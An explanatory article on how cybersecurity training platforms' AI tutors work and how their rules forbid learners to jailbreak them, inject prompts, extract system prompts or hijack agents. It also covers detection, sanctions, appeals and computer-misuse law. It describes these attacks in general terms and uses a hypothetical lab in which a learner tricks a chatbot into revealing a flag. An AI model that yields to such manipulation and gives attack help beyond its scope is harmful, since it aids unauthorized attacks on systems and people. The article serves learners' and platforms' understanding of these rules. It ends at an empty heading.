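# Manipulating AI Assistants into Unauthorized Offensive Security Guidance, and Why Training Platforms Prohibit It

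## Training platforms and their AI assistants

Cybersecurity training platforms are online services that teach people how to attack computer systems, mostly by giving them practice systems to break into. Many now offer an AI assistant, a chat program running on a large language model, that answers learners' questions and gives hints. The assistant has to discuss hacking because the course teaches it, but platforms forbid learners to manipulate it into giving unauthorized offensive guidance. Such guidance is help with attacking a system whose owner has not agreed to the attack, or help beyond what the platform lets the assistant give that learner. Skillable (2026), for example, forbids attempts to "jailbreak" its AI Mentor, which means getting a model to give help that its safeguards should withhold. To understand why platforms that teach hacking have this rule, one needs to know what learners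 do on them and what the assistant can access.

### Labs, flags and capture-the-flag exercises

TryHackMe, Hack The Box and OffSec are three well-known training platforms, and the basic unit on each is the lab, an isolated practice environment that the platform assigns to a learner as a permitted target. In TryHackMe's *Tutorial*, a simple example, the learner uses a web page to start a target machine and the AttackBox, a computer in the browser from which she attacks the target. She can also use her own computer, connected to the platform's network through a VPN (an encrypted link into a private network). TryHackMe calls its exercises rooms, and freeCodeCamp's *Hack Your First Machine* describes each room as an isolated lab with its own target and attack machines. Although the targets are artificial, TryHackMe (2026), in the usage policy that took effect on 28 August, tells learners that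 the attack tools and techniques are real, and gives this as the reason for having rules about where to use them.

Hack The Box's *Introduction to HTB Labs* lists several types of lab. Machines are single vulnerable virtual machines (computers simulated in software, which the platform can wipe and restart at will). Challenges are small applications for practising one technique, and Pro Labs imitate a whole corporate network. Sherlocks train defenders to investigate an attack after the fact.

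Learners may share a lab even when it is isolated from the outside world. OffSec gives learners dedicated lab machines, which they reach over a VPN. Gordon's *How to Play Machines*, an older guide to Hack The Box, says that the current Machines for free accounts stay online all the time, and that anyone who resets one erases the progress of every other user working on it.

To check that a learner has broken into a target, the platform hides a flag on it, a piece of text that she can normally read only after a successful attack. She submits the text as proof. OffSec keeps its flags in files named "local.txt" and "proof.txt", each holding a random string. If a machine has both files, OffSec counts it as finished only when the learner has submitted both strings. On its module labs, the exercises inside the course text, OffSec also changes the flag each time the learner restores the machine to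 its starting state, and says that this encourages people to do the work themselves. A changing flag stops a learner from copying a friend's string, but she can still follow complete instructions from a friend or an AI assistant on her own machine and collect a genuine flag. An assistant that gives too much away can therefore spoil the exercise even if no one attacks anything outside the lab.

These exercises are called capture-the-flag, or CTF. TryHackMe's *What Is CTF Hacking?* explains that in the usual competition format, players choose from a board of challenges worth different numbers of points. In the other format, each team defends its own vulnerable server while attacking the other teams' servers. Some challenges involve no break-in and instead consist of cracking a cipher or tracing a person through public sources. The same guide tells beginners that the weaknesses in its web challenges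 are those of real applications, and that the skills carry over directly to professional testing. This is a selling point, but it also creates a difficulty for an AI assistant. The platform can isolate the practice machine but not an explanation of how to attack it, which will often work just as well on another machine with the same fault.

### Echo, KAI and the Mentor

TryHackMe introduced its AI assistant, Echo, in September 2025. TryHackMe's *How AI Is Changing the Way We Learn Cybersecurity* presents Echo as help for learners who get stuck. A learner puzzled by a scan result, for example, can ask Echo about it immediately instead of searching forums. Echo gives hints without spoiling the exercise, explains concepts in simple language and comments on mistakes. For experienced learners, it summarizes long tool output and suggests other approaches. According to the announcement, Echo refers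 to what the learner is doing in the lab, but this promotional text does not specify whether Echo receives only the text of the current task or also the contents of the learner's screen. The listed functions are all conversational and do not include running commands.

OffSec's assistant, KAI (Knowledge Artificial Intelligence), is older. OffSec (2024) launched it in beta for learners on PEN-200, its course in penetration testing (attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses). KAI now also serves SEC-100, and a version for corporate customers, KAI LE, covers the whole course library. OffSec calls KAI a supplement to human mentors and limits it to the company's own material, so its answers on unrelated subjects are unreliable. KAI helps with module labs and with the capstone exercises at the end of each module, in which learners must break into several machines. OffSec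 prohibits learners from using it during certification exams or to write the exam report.

KAI can't retrieve the learner's identity, subscription, lab access or exam history. Until a recent update let learners add screenshots from supported labs, its only information about a lab was what they typed or pasted in. OffSec still advises learners to copy the exact wording of a capstone exercise into the chat. The help page describes no way for KAI to type or run anything itself, so it too only provides answers in chat.

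KAI LE can still discuss openly offensive techniques. OffSec's published sample requests for it include one for a script that finds database servers on a network and gathers basic information about them, along with others for detecting attacks and hardening servers. OffSec suggests that learners begin such a request by giving the model a role, such as penetration tester. Discussing attacks and even having the model adopt an attacker's role are therefore ordinary uses of the product, and neither is enough by itself to indicate abuse.

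Skillable's AI Mentor goes further than the other two. Skillable hosts practical computing labs, on security and other subjects, for organizations that run their own training, and the Mentor appears as a tab beside the lab's instructions. Its purpose is to help the learner complete the lab she is in. Skillable's *How the Mentor Works in the Lab Client* sets out what the lab software passes along without her having to type it:

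- who she is, her organization, and whether she is a student, an instructor or a lab author
- the page of instructions she is reading
- the machine she is connected to
- her language and display settings

The software updates this information as she turns pages or switches machines. The Mentor can also take screenshots with her permission, and the terms that learners accept warn that it may do so silently when a question requires it. It can move her to another page of the instructions, but it can type a command into the practice machine's console only after she clicks a button to approve it. Skillable does not let the Mentor end or extend a lab, grade it, log in for the learner or access anyone else's session.

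### How such an assistant is built

None of the three companies publishes a full account of how its assistant is built, but the general pattern is well known, and most of it can be seen in the settings for a related product, Skillable's *Practice Assistant*, which generates extra exercises inside a lab. The lab writer picks a topic and a language model, writes a system prompt, and ticks a box to supply the lab's instructions as background. Universities build their teaching assistants from similar parts. The control panel in Syracuse University's *mentorAI Settings & Options* has separate tabs for the model, prompts, safety filters and tools.

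Most training platforms rent access to a model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The developer trains the model on a very large body of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. When a platform uses the model as a tutor, it still has whatever knowledge of hacking it learned in training, including a good deal that no course covers.

The system prompt turns the general model into the platform's assistant. It is a set of standing instructions, written in ordinary language, that the model receives before the learner's first message. The University of Toronto's *AI virtual tutor* (2025) recommends that a tutor's prompt have four parts: the tutor's role, its task, the requirements it must meet, and specific instructions, including the boundaries it must keep. A security platform might write that the assistant is a tutor for one lab and should give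 a hint before an answer.

Course material is another layer. The software can include it in every request, or search a collection of documents and send only the relevant passages. A guide from the CUNY AI Lab has teachers check the system prompt and this "knowledge collection" separately, because a tutor with good instructions can still use the wrong documents, or none. The learner's messages and the earlier conversation form the next layer. Some assistants also have tools, which are functions outside the model that it can call, for example to take a screenshot or enter a command.

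Suppose a learner scans her lab machine for network services, sees one result marked "filtered", and asks the assistant what that means. The lab software attaches the instructions page she has open and the machine's name. The platform's server puts the system prompt in front and adds a course passage on scanning. The model receives all of this as one long text, with markers separating the platform's instructions from the learner's words, and generates an answer a fragment at a time. "Filtered" means that something, probably a firewall, is blocking the scanner's probes, so the scan can't determine whether a service is listening there. Because the system prompt includes an instruction to give hints, the answer may end by referring her to the course's section on firewalls. If the assistant has tools, the software might fetch an image of her screen before the model answers, or offer to enter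 another command afterward.

She wrote one short sentence, but the model received perhaps several pages, most of which she never saw. The platform's instructions, called the system prompt, and her question both reached the model as text. Developers train their models to give the system prompt more weight than what a user types, and this usually works. But this is a learned tendency, and the model has no equivalent of the file permissions an operating system uses to keep ordinary users out of an administrator's files.

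### From answering to acting

An AI agent is an AI assistant that can also act, by running commands or reading files, for example. By this definition Echo and KAI, as their makers describe them, are plain assistants, while the Mentor is an agent on a short lead. Others have more freedom. In one TryHackMe exercise about investigating a security incident, the learner works with an AI helper that determines for itself when to use its tools, going by what she has written. (TryHackMe keeps such helpers apart from Echo, and runs a separate AI Agent Platform for use inside exercises.)

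When an assistant only answers questions, the learner has to read and copy each command and decide which machine to run it on, so a wrong or manipulated answer has no effect until she acts on it. This does little to stop a learner who means harm, since pasting a command takes a few seconds, but it protects everyone else fairly well. An agent reduces or removes these steps, so its mistakes can directly affect a running system. Skillable holds learners responsible for damage to their labs from any command they approve, and notes that labs are generally disposable. On a shared practice machine, a bad command could also make other people lose their work.

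An agent in an internet-connected lab can also send commands to outside systems. The Mentor's terms tell learners not to use its actions against systems or data outside the lab, which suggests that Skillable can't count on every lab being isolated. An agent takes in more than what the learner types. It also processes screenshots and files, and in a security lab someone may have deliberately put hostile content in those files as part of the exercise. A chat-only assistant encounters the same material when a learner pastes it in, but the worst it can then do is give a bad answer.

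### Whose rules apply

A learner who opens one of these assistants is usually subject to more than one organization's rules. The model developer sets conditions for everyone who builds on its model and has trained some limits into the model itself. Learners may not know who the developer is. The Mentor's terms name Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and OffSec's *AI Powered Learning Tools for Enterprise Teams FAQ* names Anthropic for the tools that help managers plan training, but neither Echo's announcement nor KAI's help page names a model. At Skillable, the developer can differ from one lab to the next. Skillable's *Mentor* explains that a lab's author can connect the tab to any compatible service by entering a different address, and Skillable also lets customers bring their own model.

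The platform writes the system prompt and the terms of use. Hack The Box's *Acceptable Use Policy* covers what users do with the company's technology and how they treat one another. On matters concerning the Mentor, Skillable's terms for the Mentor take precedence over any other agreement that governs the lab. When the Mentor's advice conflicts with instructions from the lab or the instructor, those instructions take precedence.

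An employer or school that pays for a learner's access can also restrict her use of the assistant. At OffSec, its administrators can switch KAI off for a whole team, and their setting overrides the consent of individual members. Hack The Box gives corporate administrators the same power over HTB Coach, an assistant that explains course sections and sets quizzes. *Bringing AI-augmented learning to your cyber journey* (Hack The Box, 2026) also advises them to write their own guidelines, so that staff keep to the training material and don't paste details of internal networks into the chat. An employee who asks about her company's own servers may be following the platform's rules but breaking her employer's.

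## What the platforms' rules forbid and how they are enforced

Four companies published rules in 2026 that bear on manipulating an AI assistant. Hack The Box's current policy took effect on 1 April. Skillable last updated its terms for the Mentor on 18 August, and TryHackMe (2026) replaced its usage policy on 28 August. Immersive's *AI Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), the newest of the four, took effect on 29 September. Immersive sells security training with hands-on labs to organizations and has added a chatbot to the labs that offers hints without giving away the answer.

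The four companies' rules contain narrower prohibitions that together cover most of what "unauthorized offensive guidance" means, though none of them uses that phrase. Some clauses bar learners from getting around an assistant's limits, whatever their purpose. Others bar them from preparing or carrying out attacks on real systems, whether or not they tricked an assistant into helping.

| What the rules address | Hack The Box | Immersive | Skillable | TryHackMe |
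|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting around the assistant's limits | Bans making an AI system act outside its purpose or scope | Bans evading filters, system prompts, guardrails or rate limits, and overriding an agent's instructions | Bans bypassing safety rules, topic boundaries or usage limits | Leaves AI features to separate AI Terms of Use; bans probing the platform in general |
| Extracting hidden information | Bans revealing system prompts, model design, configuration or training data | Bans extracting system prompts, model weights and design, or training data | Bans extracting system prompts, lab credentials or other users' data | Bans unauthorized access to the platform and other customers' data |
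| Preparing real attacks | Bans manipulation that enables anything else the policy forbids | Bans making working malware, exploits or phishing campaigns for real-world use | Bans generating unlawful or harmful content | Bans developing tools or techniques for use on third parties without their authorization |
| Reaching outside systems | Bans attacking or scanning them from any of its environments | Bans directing AI features at systems the user neither owns nor has permission to test | Bans using the Mentor's actions outside the lab | Bans using its machines or VPN against them |
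| Attacking an AI system as an exercise | No exception written for AI | Exception with two limits | No exception | No exception written for AI, but lab content in general is open to attack |

### What the clauses cover

Hack The Box has the broadest clause. In section 4.5 of its policy it forbids attempts to manipulate, exploit or probe any of its features, AI systems included, with the "intent or effect" of:

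- causing the system to act outside its intended purpose or operational scope
- revealing system prompts, model architecture, configuration, training data or internal logic
- extracting or reconstructing data beyond what the system normally provides to the user
- enabling any activity that the policy prohibits

The ban on enabling other prohibited activity extends the policy's other rules to use of the assistant. Elsewhere in the policy, Hack The Box forbids learners to use techniques from the platform against any person or system outside a training environment. A learner who manipulates the assistant into planning an attack on a real company therefore breaches section 4.5 before attacking anything. The ban also covers cheating, because Hack The Box forbids having an automated system produce assessed work on the learner's behalf.

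The words "intent or effect" widen the clause further. A learner who probes the assistant for its system prompt out of curiosity has the intent, even if it refuses. Another who feeds it strange inputs for fun and finds that it has started writing attack tools has produced the effect without meaning to. Both were probing the system. Someone who asks an ordinary question and gets an answer the assistant should have withheld has probably broken no rule, although "probe" is vague and Hack The Box does not define it.

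A separate clause forbids bypassing security, access control or content moderation features, whether by technical means or by social engineering, which normally means deceiving people to get access. Hack The Box gives phishing and fake login portals as examples. The general wording would arguably cover a false story told to an AI assistant, but section 4.5 makes that broader reading unnecessary.

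The AI clause is a recent addition. The lists of prohibited uses and security violations in Hack The Box's *User Agreement on Acceptable Use of the Services* (2022) do not mention AI. They ban obtaining information through means the company had not intentionally provided, which could have covered a leaked system prompt but would have been harder to apply to a chatbot that explained too much.

Immersive prohibits particular techniques, whereas Hack The Box prohibits outcomes. Immersive's ban on jailbreaking covers evading, disabling or circumventing an assistant's safeguards. Its next clause covers prompt injection and "goal hijacking" (replacing an AI agent's assigned task with another), and prohibits overriding an agent's instructions to force it to perform unauthorized tasks, run unintended commands or access restricted systems. This clause is mostly about AI that can act, so it would matter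 more for something like Skillable's Mentor than for a chatbot that only writes answers.

Another Immersive clause, headed "No Real-World Weaponization", forbids users to design, optimize, generate or execute functional malware, ransomware, exploit payloads (the code that an attack delivers to its target) or phishing campaigns for deployment outside the platform. A learner who gets a working exploit from an assistant for use on a real target has broken this rule, even if she asked for it plainly, without jailbreaking the assistant.

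The weaponization clause alone would leave a gap, because a learner could get an explanation of how to break into a certain kind of server without asking for any code, and the explanation isn't malware or a payload. Immersive's general ban on facilitating a violation of the law fills much of that gap when the learner intends to use the explanation illegally. If she jailbroke the assistant to get it, the jailbreak clause applies whatever she intended.

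Of the four platforms, only Skillable names topic boundaries. It also forbids using the Mentor for purposes unrelated to the lab. Suppose a learner in a lab on Windows servers persuades the Mentor to help her test her own home router. The request is harmless and legal, since she owns the router, but it still breaks Skillable's rule, which is partly a limit on what the product is for.

The only rule about AI features in TryHackMe's general policy is that using them "as intended" is fine. A clause banning jailbreaking Echo by name would belong in the AI Terms of Use, so the general policy doesn't show whether the company has one. The rest of the policy still partly covers jailbreaking. It allows learners to attack the labs but forbids them to scan, probe, test or exploit the platform itself. It lists websites, applications and APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data) as parts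 of the platform. The list doesn't mention AI assistants, but Echo is presumably one of the applications.

Asking Echo for help with a real attack is easier to classify, because TryHackMe forbids using the platform to develop or refine tools, payloads or techniques intended for use against a third party without that party's authorization. Like Immersive's weaponization clause, this rule applies whether or not the learner manipulated the assistant.

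Learners who find a weakness in the platform have a legitimate way to report it. Hack The Box runs a vulnerability disclosure programme. TryHackMe allows testing of its platform only under its own disclosure policy or, if it hasn't published one, with prior written permission. A learner who finds a flaw in TryHackMe by accident during ordinary use must report it, must not explore it further, and must not tell anyone else until the company has dealt with it. Neither company states whether a jailbreak of its assistant counts as a vulnerability, so a learner who wants to test one deliberately would be wise to ask first.

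### Exercises in which learners may attack an AI

Security professionals increasingly need to know how to attack AI systems, and a flat ban would make that impossible to teach. Immersive therefore makes an exception for a "Permitted Exercise", a designated, interactive exercise that teaches offensive or defensive techniques. Learners may use adversarial prompting (inputs written to make a model misbehave), jailbreaking and system prompt injection only when the exercise requires it, and only inside the exercise's isolated environment.

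In a hypothetical lab, a fictional bank's chatbot guards a flag, and the learner's task is to make the chatbot reveal it. She may use any of the three techniques on that chatbot, because the exercise calls for them and the chatbot is inside the lab. If she gets stuck and tries the same techniques on Immersive's hint assistant to get the solution, she fails both tests, because the exercise didn't ask her to attack the assistant and the assistant is not part of the isolated environment.

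Even inside the lab, the exception covers a technique only if the exercise calls for it. For example, a forensic exercise might include an AI helper that summarizes log files. The helper is within the isolated environment, but the learner's task is to investigate an intrusion, which doesn't require jailbreaking the helper, so the exception would not protect her if she did.

Immersive's list of prohibitions opens awkwardly with "Except during a Permitted Exercise". A narrow reading of this phrase is much more plausible than a literal one: a learner may attack the designated AI system during an exercise, but every other rule stays in force. Taken literally, the phrase would suspend the whole list during an exercise, including the ban on breaking the law, which can't be the intention. The exception itself covers only three techniques, and the rule that learners must keep any malicious code they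 develop or analyze inside the virtual environment, and may not download or export it, makes sense only during exercises.

Hack The Box has written no such exception into section 4.5, but the section does not necessarily forbid an exercise with a deliberately vulnerable chatbot. Hack The Box lets learners exploit the labs and challenges it assigns to them, and a chatbot built to be fooled is serving its intended purpose when a learner fools it. Learners at TryHackMe can make a similar argument, because its rules put deliberately vulnerable lab content in scope for attack. On both platforms, the permission comes from general rules about labs, and learners have to work out for themselves which AI system is the target and which is there to help them.

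### OffSec's exam rule

OffSec's exam ban on KAI is part of a wider rule against using AI chatbots and language models, including ChatGPT and Gemini, in most of its certification exams. Unlike a ban on manipulating an assistant, this rule covers any use, so a candidate breaks it even by asking an innocent question and getting a harmless answer.

OffSec prohibits chatbots because they are capable enough that using one resembles getting help from another person. It also treats pasting exam material into a chatbot as sharing confidential information with a third party. Candidates may keep using AI features that don't take direct requests for help, such as the AI summaries in Google's search results, provided these don't give unauthorized assistance.

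OffSec makes exceptions for two exams. It allows chatbots in the exam for OSEE, a certification in exploit development, and has "strongly encouraged" candidates to use them in the OSAI exam, because that exam partly assesses how well candidates use AI.

The rule is older than KAI. ITPro's *Offensive Security bans use of ChatGPT in cyber security certification exams* describes OffSec, then known as Offensive Security, as the second major IT organization to ban ChatGPT, after the programming site Stack Overflow. TCM Security, another certification company, allows candidates to use AI if they disclose how they used it and the work demonstrates their own understanding, according to its *AI Tools and Certification Exams*. A candidate on such an exam could follow the exam's rules and still break the assistant's terms by jailbreaking it.

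Under OffSec's *Academic Policy* (2026), a learner who breaks the exam rule can lose all existing OffSec certifications and be barred for life from OffSec's courses, exams and future purchases. OffSec decides at its sole discretion, and the policy describes no appeal. The policy also forbids using skills from OffSec's courses illegally, unethically or to harm anyone, so someone who got attack instructions out of KAI and used them on a real target could face the same penalties. It has no clause about manipulating KAI itself.

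### How the companies detect and judge violations

A company can usually discover attempts to manipulate its chatbot only by keeping or scanning conversations. Skillable is the most explicit about doing so. It records every conversation with the Mentor, including the learner's messages and permission choices, the replies, any screenshots, and technical data such as timestamps. Skillable uses the recordings to improve labs, run the service and enforce its terms. Only authorized lab administrators may read the transcripts. Skillable has not told learners how long it keeps them, and its published terms still have an unfilled placeholder for the retention period.

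Immersive reserves the right to monitor use of its AI features and may run automated checks that detect and block suspected violations. Hack The Box combines automated and manual detection with reports from users. TryHackMe's list of what it logs includes sessions, flag submissions and network activity inside labs, but not conversations with Echo. Its network logs could reveal a learner attacking an outside system from a lab, but not one who copied an answer from Echo and used it later on her own computer.

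Automated monitoring is difficult on a training platform like this because many legitimate questions are about attacks. Hack The Box promises that a person will review flagged activity before the company takes enforcement action. It may temporarily restrict access while it investigates, but it does not treat the restriction as a finding of guilt and lifts it if it finds no violation. In their AI terms, Immersive and Skillable do not promise human review before enforcement. Immersive can act on reasonable suspicion when it believes a breach puts the platform's security, availability, performance or lawful operation at risk.

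Even an unsuccessful attempt can break the rules. Hack The Box treats attempted violations, and helping others commit them, as actual violations. If a learner tries to jailbreak an assistant and it refuses, she has still broken the rule, and so has a friend who knowingly supplied the method. In 2022 Hack The Box was a little less strict and only reserved the option to treat an attempt as a breach. Immersive and Skillable also prohibit attempts. Immersive's users agree not to "use, or attempt to use" its AI features for the listed purposes, and Skillable forbids attempts to bypass the Mentor's rules or extract secrets through it.

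### Sanctions

Hack The Box has five levels of sanction: a formal warning, loss of points or leaderboard positions, removal of content, temporary suspension, and a permanent ban. It chooses among them based on the severity of the violation and the user's intent, history and cooperation. The section violated doesn't determine the penalty, so there is no fixed penalty for manipulating an AI system. Serious violations can lead to a ban without warning. For misconduct that affects integrity or exams, Hack The Box can also invalidate results and revoke certifications.

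TryHackMe uses nearly the same steps but doesn't have to start with the mildest. It can suspend individual features as well as whole accounts, so it could switch off Echo for one person. When a problem is systemic, it can suspend everyone in an organization's account. Some breaches lead to immediate permanent termination, including attacking a third party from TryHackMe's infrastructure and attacking the platform without permission. If Echo counts as part of the platform, a determined attack on it could also lead to termination. That would be an oddly heavy punishment for a single question about Echo's system prompt, but the general policy doesn't distinguish between the two.

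Skillable's sanction is much narrower. Skillable may suspend or terminate a learner's access to the Mentor while leaving the lab itself open. It designed its labs to be fully usable without the optional Mentor, so a learner who loses access can still finish the course from the written instructions, though perhaps more slowly. The narrower sanction also limits the damage from a mistaken accusation, which matters because the Mentor's terms contain no appeal procedure.

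Immersive can slow down, limit, block or suspend a user's access to its AI features, temporarily or permanently. Another clause is aimed at runaway software rather than at learners typing into a chat window. If a customer runs an autonomous model, script or agent in breach of the policy, and this causes abnormal cloud charges or penalties from an outside supplier, the customer must pay the reasonable and unavoidable costs directly caused by the breach.

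Employers and schools may become involved too. TryHackMe holds an organization responsible for its users' conduct as if it were the organization's own, and may inform it of a breach when necessary and proportionate. It says it would normally deal with the learner directly for a minor first breach. Hack The Box may also notify the organization that provided the access, if the law and their agreement allow it. An employee who jailbreaks a training assistant may therefore have to answer to her employer, even if the platform only gives her a warning.

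The four documents describe what the companies may do, but none gives enforcement figures or describes a case in which a learner lost access for manipulating an assistant. The severity of the written penalties is therefore a poor guide to what usually happens after a failed jailbreak.

### Appeals

When Hack The Box penalizes a user, it tells her what it found she did, which section of the rules she violated, what evidence it relied on and how to appeal. She has 30 days to appeal in writing. She can argue that she didn't commit the violation, that Hack The Box erred, that the penalty was disproportionate, or that there is new evidence. Someone who took no part in the original decision reviews the case and answers in writing within ten business days. If the reviewer upholds a permanent ban or a suspension of two years or more, she has 14 days to request another review by a panel with no earlier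 involvement.

A learner accused of manipulating an AI assistant may benefit most from the right to see the evidence, because the dispute will often be about whether a handful of messages show probing or just a clumsy question about the course. She could also point to the exercise she was working on, if it involved attacking an AI system.

TryHackMe has a similar procedure with the same 30-day and ten-business-day limits. It covers suspensions, terminations, and voided certifications or exam results, but not warnings or lost points. At this stage, TryHackMe invites learners who had permission to test something to show evidence of that permission. For permanent terminations and revoked certifications, the final review goes to a panel that includes someone from outside the team that made the earlier decisions.

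Neither Immersive's AI policy nor Skillable's terms for the Mentor contains an appeal procedure. A learner whose access came from an employer can ask the employer to raise the matter under its own contract with the platform. Skillable sends legal disputes to the procedure in that contract or, if there is no contract, to the courts of Hillsborough County, Florida.

### Breach of contract and crime

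A learner who breaks these rules breaches a contract. Under Hack The Box's *User Agreement* (2026), clicking "Register" or a similar button forms a binding contract that includes the acceptable use policy. TryHackMe has users accept its policy when they create an account. Skillable treats opening the Mentor's tab as agreement to its terms. Immersive attaches its AI policy to its main agreement with the customer and also applies the policy to the customer's authorized users.

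As parties to a contract, the companies can withdraw the service and could in principle sue for losses. Hack The Box reserves the right to bring legal proceedings for costs or other relief. But the loss from one jailbroken conversation would usually be small and hard to prove, so account sanctions are likely to be the main consequence.

The same conduct may also be a crime, depending on what the learner made the assistant do, but it is unclear how a court would treat a jailbreak. TryHackMe directs its users to the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Both laws mainly concern unauthorized access to computers, and neither mentions language models. Under the British Act, a person commits the basic offence by making a computer perform a function in order to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized.

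A learner has the platform's permission to chat with the assistant. If she persuades it to explain an attack, the model writes new text for her, and it is hard to say which program or data she accessed without authority. The offence of unauthorized access fits much better if she uses the assistant to obtain other users' records or lab credentials. Extracting a system prompt falls somewhere between these cases, since the prompt is existing text that the company has told her not to extract.

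In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he could use for his work. The US Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. On this reasoning, using a chatbot for a forbidden purpose would not by itself be an offence under that part of the Act. The Court did not decide whether a contract or policy can put part of a computer off limits, or whether only a technical barrier can. It is unclear whether a court would treat an assistant's refusal to answer as such a barrier.

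Using the answer on a real system is much more clearly illegal. Breaking into a computer without the owner's permission is a crime in both countries, whether the instructions came from a jailbroken assistant, a textbook or the course itself. In Britain, a learner can commit an offence before any break-in by obtaining a program or electronic data that she intends to use for computer misuse, so getting a working exploit from an assistant for that purpose could be enough. TryHackMe warns that some other countries have broader laws against possessing or distributing hacking tools. TryHackMe and Hack The Box may report suspected crimes to the authorities, and recorded conversations could then help show what the learner intended.

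## Which offensive guidance counts as unauthorized

Most of these rules depend on whether the learner has permission to attack a particular system, and TryHackMe defines that permission in the most detail. A learner may use the techniques, tools, scripts, exploits and credentials she gets through the platform against her assigned lab, systems she owns, and systems whose owner has authorized the test. The owner's authorization must be written and current, and must cover what she is about to do.

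### Permission under TryHackMe's rule

A lab is an authorized target only if TryHackMe assigned it to the learner. Suppose she scans the practice network and finds another learner's machine running the same vulnerable software as her own. The platform set that machine up as a target for someone else, so she may not attack it.

Having an account on a system doesn't make someone its owner. A learner with an account on a shopping site can change her own password, but she may not test the site's login page for flaws.

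Permission from anyone other than the owner doesn't count either. For example, if a design agency built and still maintains a website that its client owns, the agency's manager can't authorize a test of it.

TryHackMe explains the remaining conditions one by one:

- **Documented** means that she can produce the permission. An approval sent to an old work email account that she can no longer open was once good evidence, but she can't show it to anyone now.
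- **Current** means that the permission has neither expired nor been withdrawn. A tester whose contract ended on Friday can't go back on Monday to check one more thing.
- **Written** means recorded, so a spoken "go ahead" from the head of IT over lunch is not enough.
- **Covering the testing** means that the permission extends to this test and not just to something close to it. If a company has agreed to a test of its public website and the tester finds a way from there into the payroll server, she needs further permission before she touches the payroll server.

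TryHackMe also says that none of its communications, including lab briefs, hints and support replies, authorize an attack on anything beyond the assigned labs. If a lab teaches a technique, "that is instruction, not consent from the owner of some other system." An AI assistant's assurance that a test is fine wouldn't authorize it either, since the assistant can't consent on behalf of a system's owner.

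Hack The Box words its rule less carefully. Its ban on using the platform's techniques against outside systems has no exception for an owner's consent. The clause's heading, "No malicious application of skills", makes it fairly clear that Hack The Box means attacks without permission. Read literally, though, the ban would stop graduates from working as penetration testers, the career many are training for.

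### What British law adds

British law defines unauthorized access more simply than TryHackMe does. Under section 17 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person's access is unauthorized if she isn't entitled to control that kind of access herself and has no consent from anyone who is. The Act does not require written consent, so a spoken agreement from the right person can make a test lawful even though the test still breaks TryHackMe's rule. Written consent is still much safer, because the tester may have to prove what the owner agreed to.

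Consent in the Act applies to access "of the kind in question", so permission for one kind of access doesn't extend to every other kind. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, its guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, illustrates this with the Allison case. An employee was allowed to open certain client accounts as part of her job, but she deliberately obtained other data that she knew she had no authority to see and passed it to people who forged credit cards. The House of Lords held that her conduct came within the offence of unauthorized access. It also held that an employee is guilty only if the employer has clearly defined the limits of the employee's authority. A vague agreement about scope can therefore create problems for both parties.

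The offender must also know that the access is unauthorized. According to the CPS, recklessness isn't enough. A tester who mistypes an address and unknowingly probes the wrong company's server has exceeded her permission but has not committed this offence. If she notices the mistake and continues, she has the required knowledge.

Under the Computer Misuse Act, the maximum sentence for unauthorized access is two years in prison. It is ten years for someone who knowingly does an unauthorized act and intends to impair a computer, or is reckless about impairing it, even temporarily. A tester might commit this offence if her contract excluded tests that flood a server with traffic and she ran one anyway, taking the client's shop offline for an hour. The maximum is 14 years, or life in the gravest cases, for unauthorized acts that cause or risk serious damage to such things as human welfare, the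 economy or national security.

Section 3A matters most for an AI assistant because it covers help given or obtained before any attack. It applies to anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or obtains a program or data for computer misuse, and to anyone who supplies it believing that such use is likely. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

The Act's word for such material is "article". A written explanation of an attack is electronic data, so on a literal reading it might count as an article, as an exploit script would, although the CPS says the offence was a response to the market in malware and "hacker tools".

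Merely possessing an article is not an offence. When prosecutors decide whether a supplier believed criminal use was likely, the CPS tells them to look at what the article does and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it. Posting a tool openly looks worse for the supplier than sending it to a vetted list of security professionals. Prosecutors also ask whether the developer made it solely for crime, whether it is sold through legitimate channels, and whether many people use it for legitimate work. A learner who gets an exploit from an assistant for her own lab is at little risk under section 3A. If she then posts the exploit on a forum where people are asking how to break into a particular company, she may have committed the supply offence, even if she never attacks anything herself.

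### What American law adds

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization, or to exceed authorized access, and thereby obtain information from a "protected computer". That term covers any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice includes almost anything connected to the internet. The Act defines "exceeds authorized access" as using permitted access to obtain or alter information one is not entitled to obtain or alter, but it doesn't define "authorization". Courts have therefore had to work out much of the boundary, as in the *Van Buren* case about the police officer's database search.

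A first offence of obtaining information carries up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for financial gain or to further another crime, or if the information was worth more than $5,000. Intentionally damaging a computer without authorization is punishable by up to ten years. Victims can also sue in some cases, such as when their losses reach $5,000 within a year.

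The Act has no general offence of making or obtaining hacking tools like the one in Britain's section 3A. It does prohibit trafficking in passwords and similar information with intent to defraud, and it punishes attempts and conspiracies. An American learner who obtains an exploit as part of an agreed plan to break into a company could be liable for conspiracy. In Britain, obtaining it with that intention would be an offence even if she acted alone.

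Both laws can apply to a learner at once. English courts can hear a case if either the accused or the target was in England and Wales, and the CPS says it may also be enough that the attack passed through a server there.

### Research without the owner's permission

Security researchers sometimes look for flaws in systems without permission, intending to report what they find. British law has no special defence for them. The CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for one, argues in *CyberUp view on the DoJ's new guidance for prosecutors* that the US Justice Department's approach is better because it takes intent into account. The department's guidance describes good-faith research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security.

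Portugal has gone further and changed its law. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) reports that Portuguese researchers acting in good faith escape punishment if they look only for vulnerabilities, report them immediately and avoid harmful methods such as installing malware. Within ten days of the flaw being fixed, they must also delete any data they obtained. The British government has included reform of the 1990 Act in a National Security Bill announced in the King's Speech, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*.

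Such reforms would not change what a platform allows. A researcher in Lisbon might lawfully test a stranger's website and still break TryHackMe's rule by using an exploit from one of its labs. The rule requires the owner's written permission and has no exception for good intentions.

### When the target's owner agrees but the platform does not

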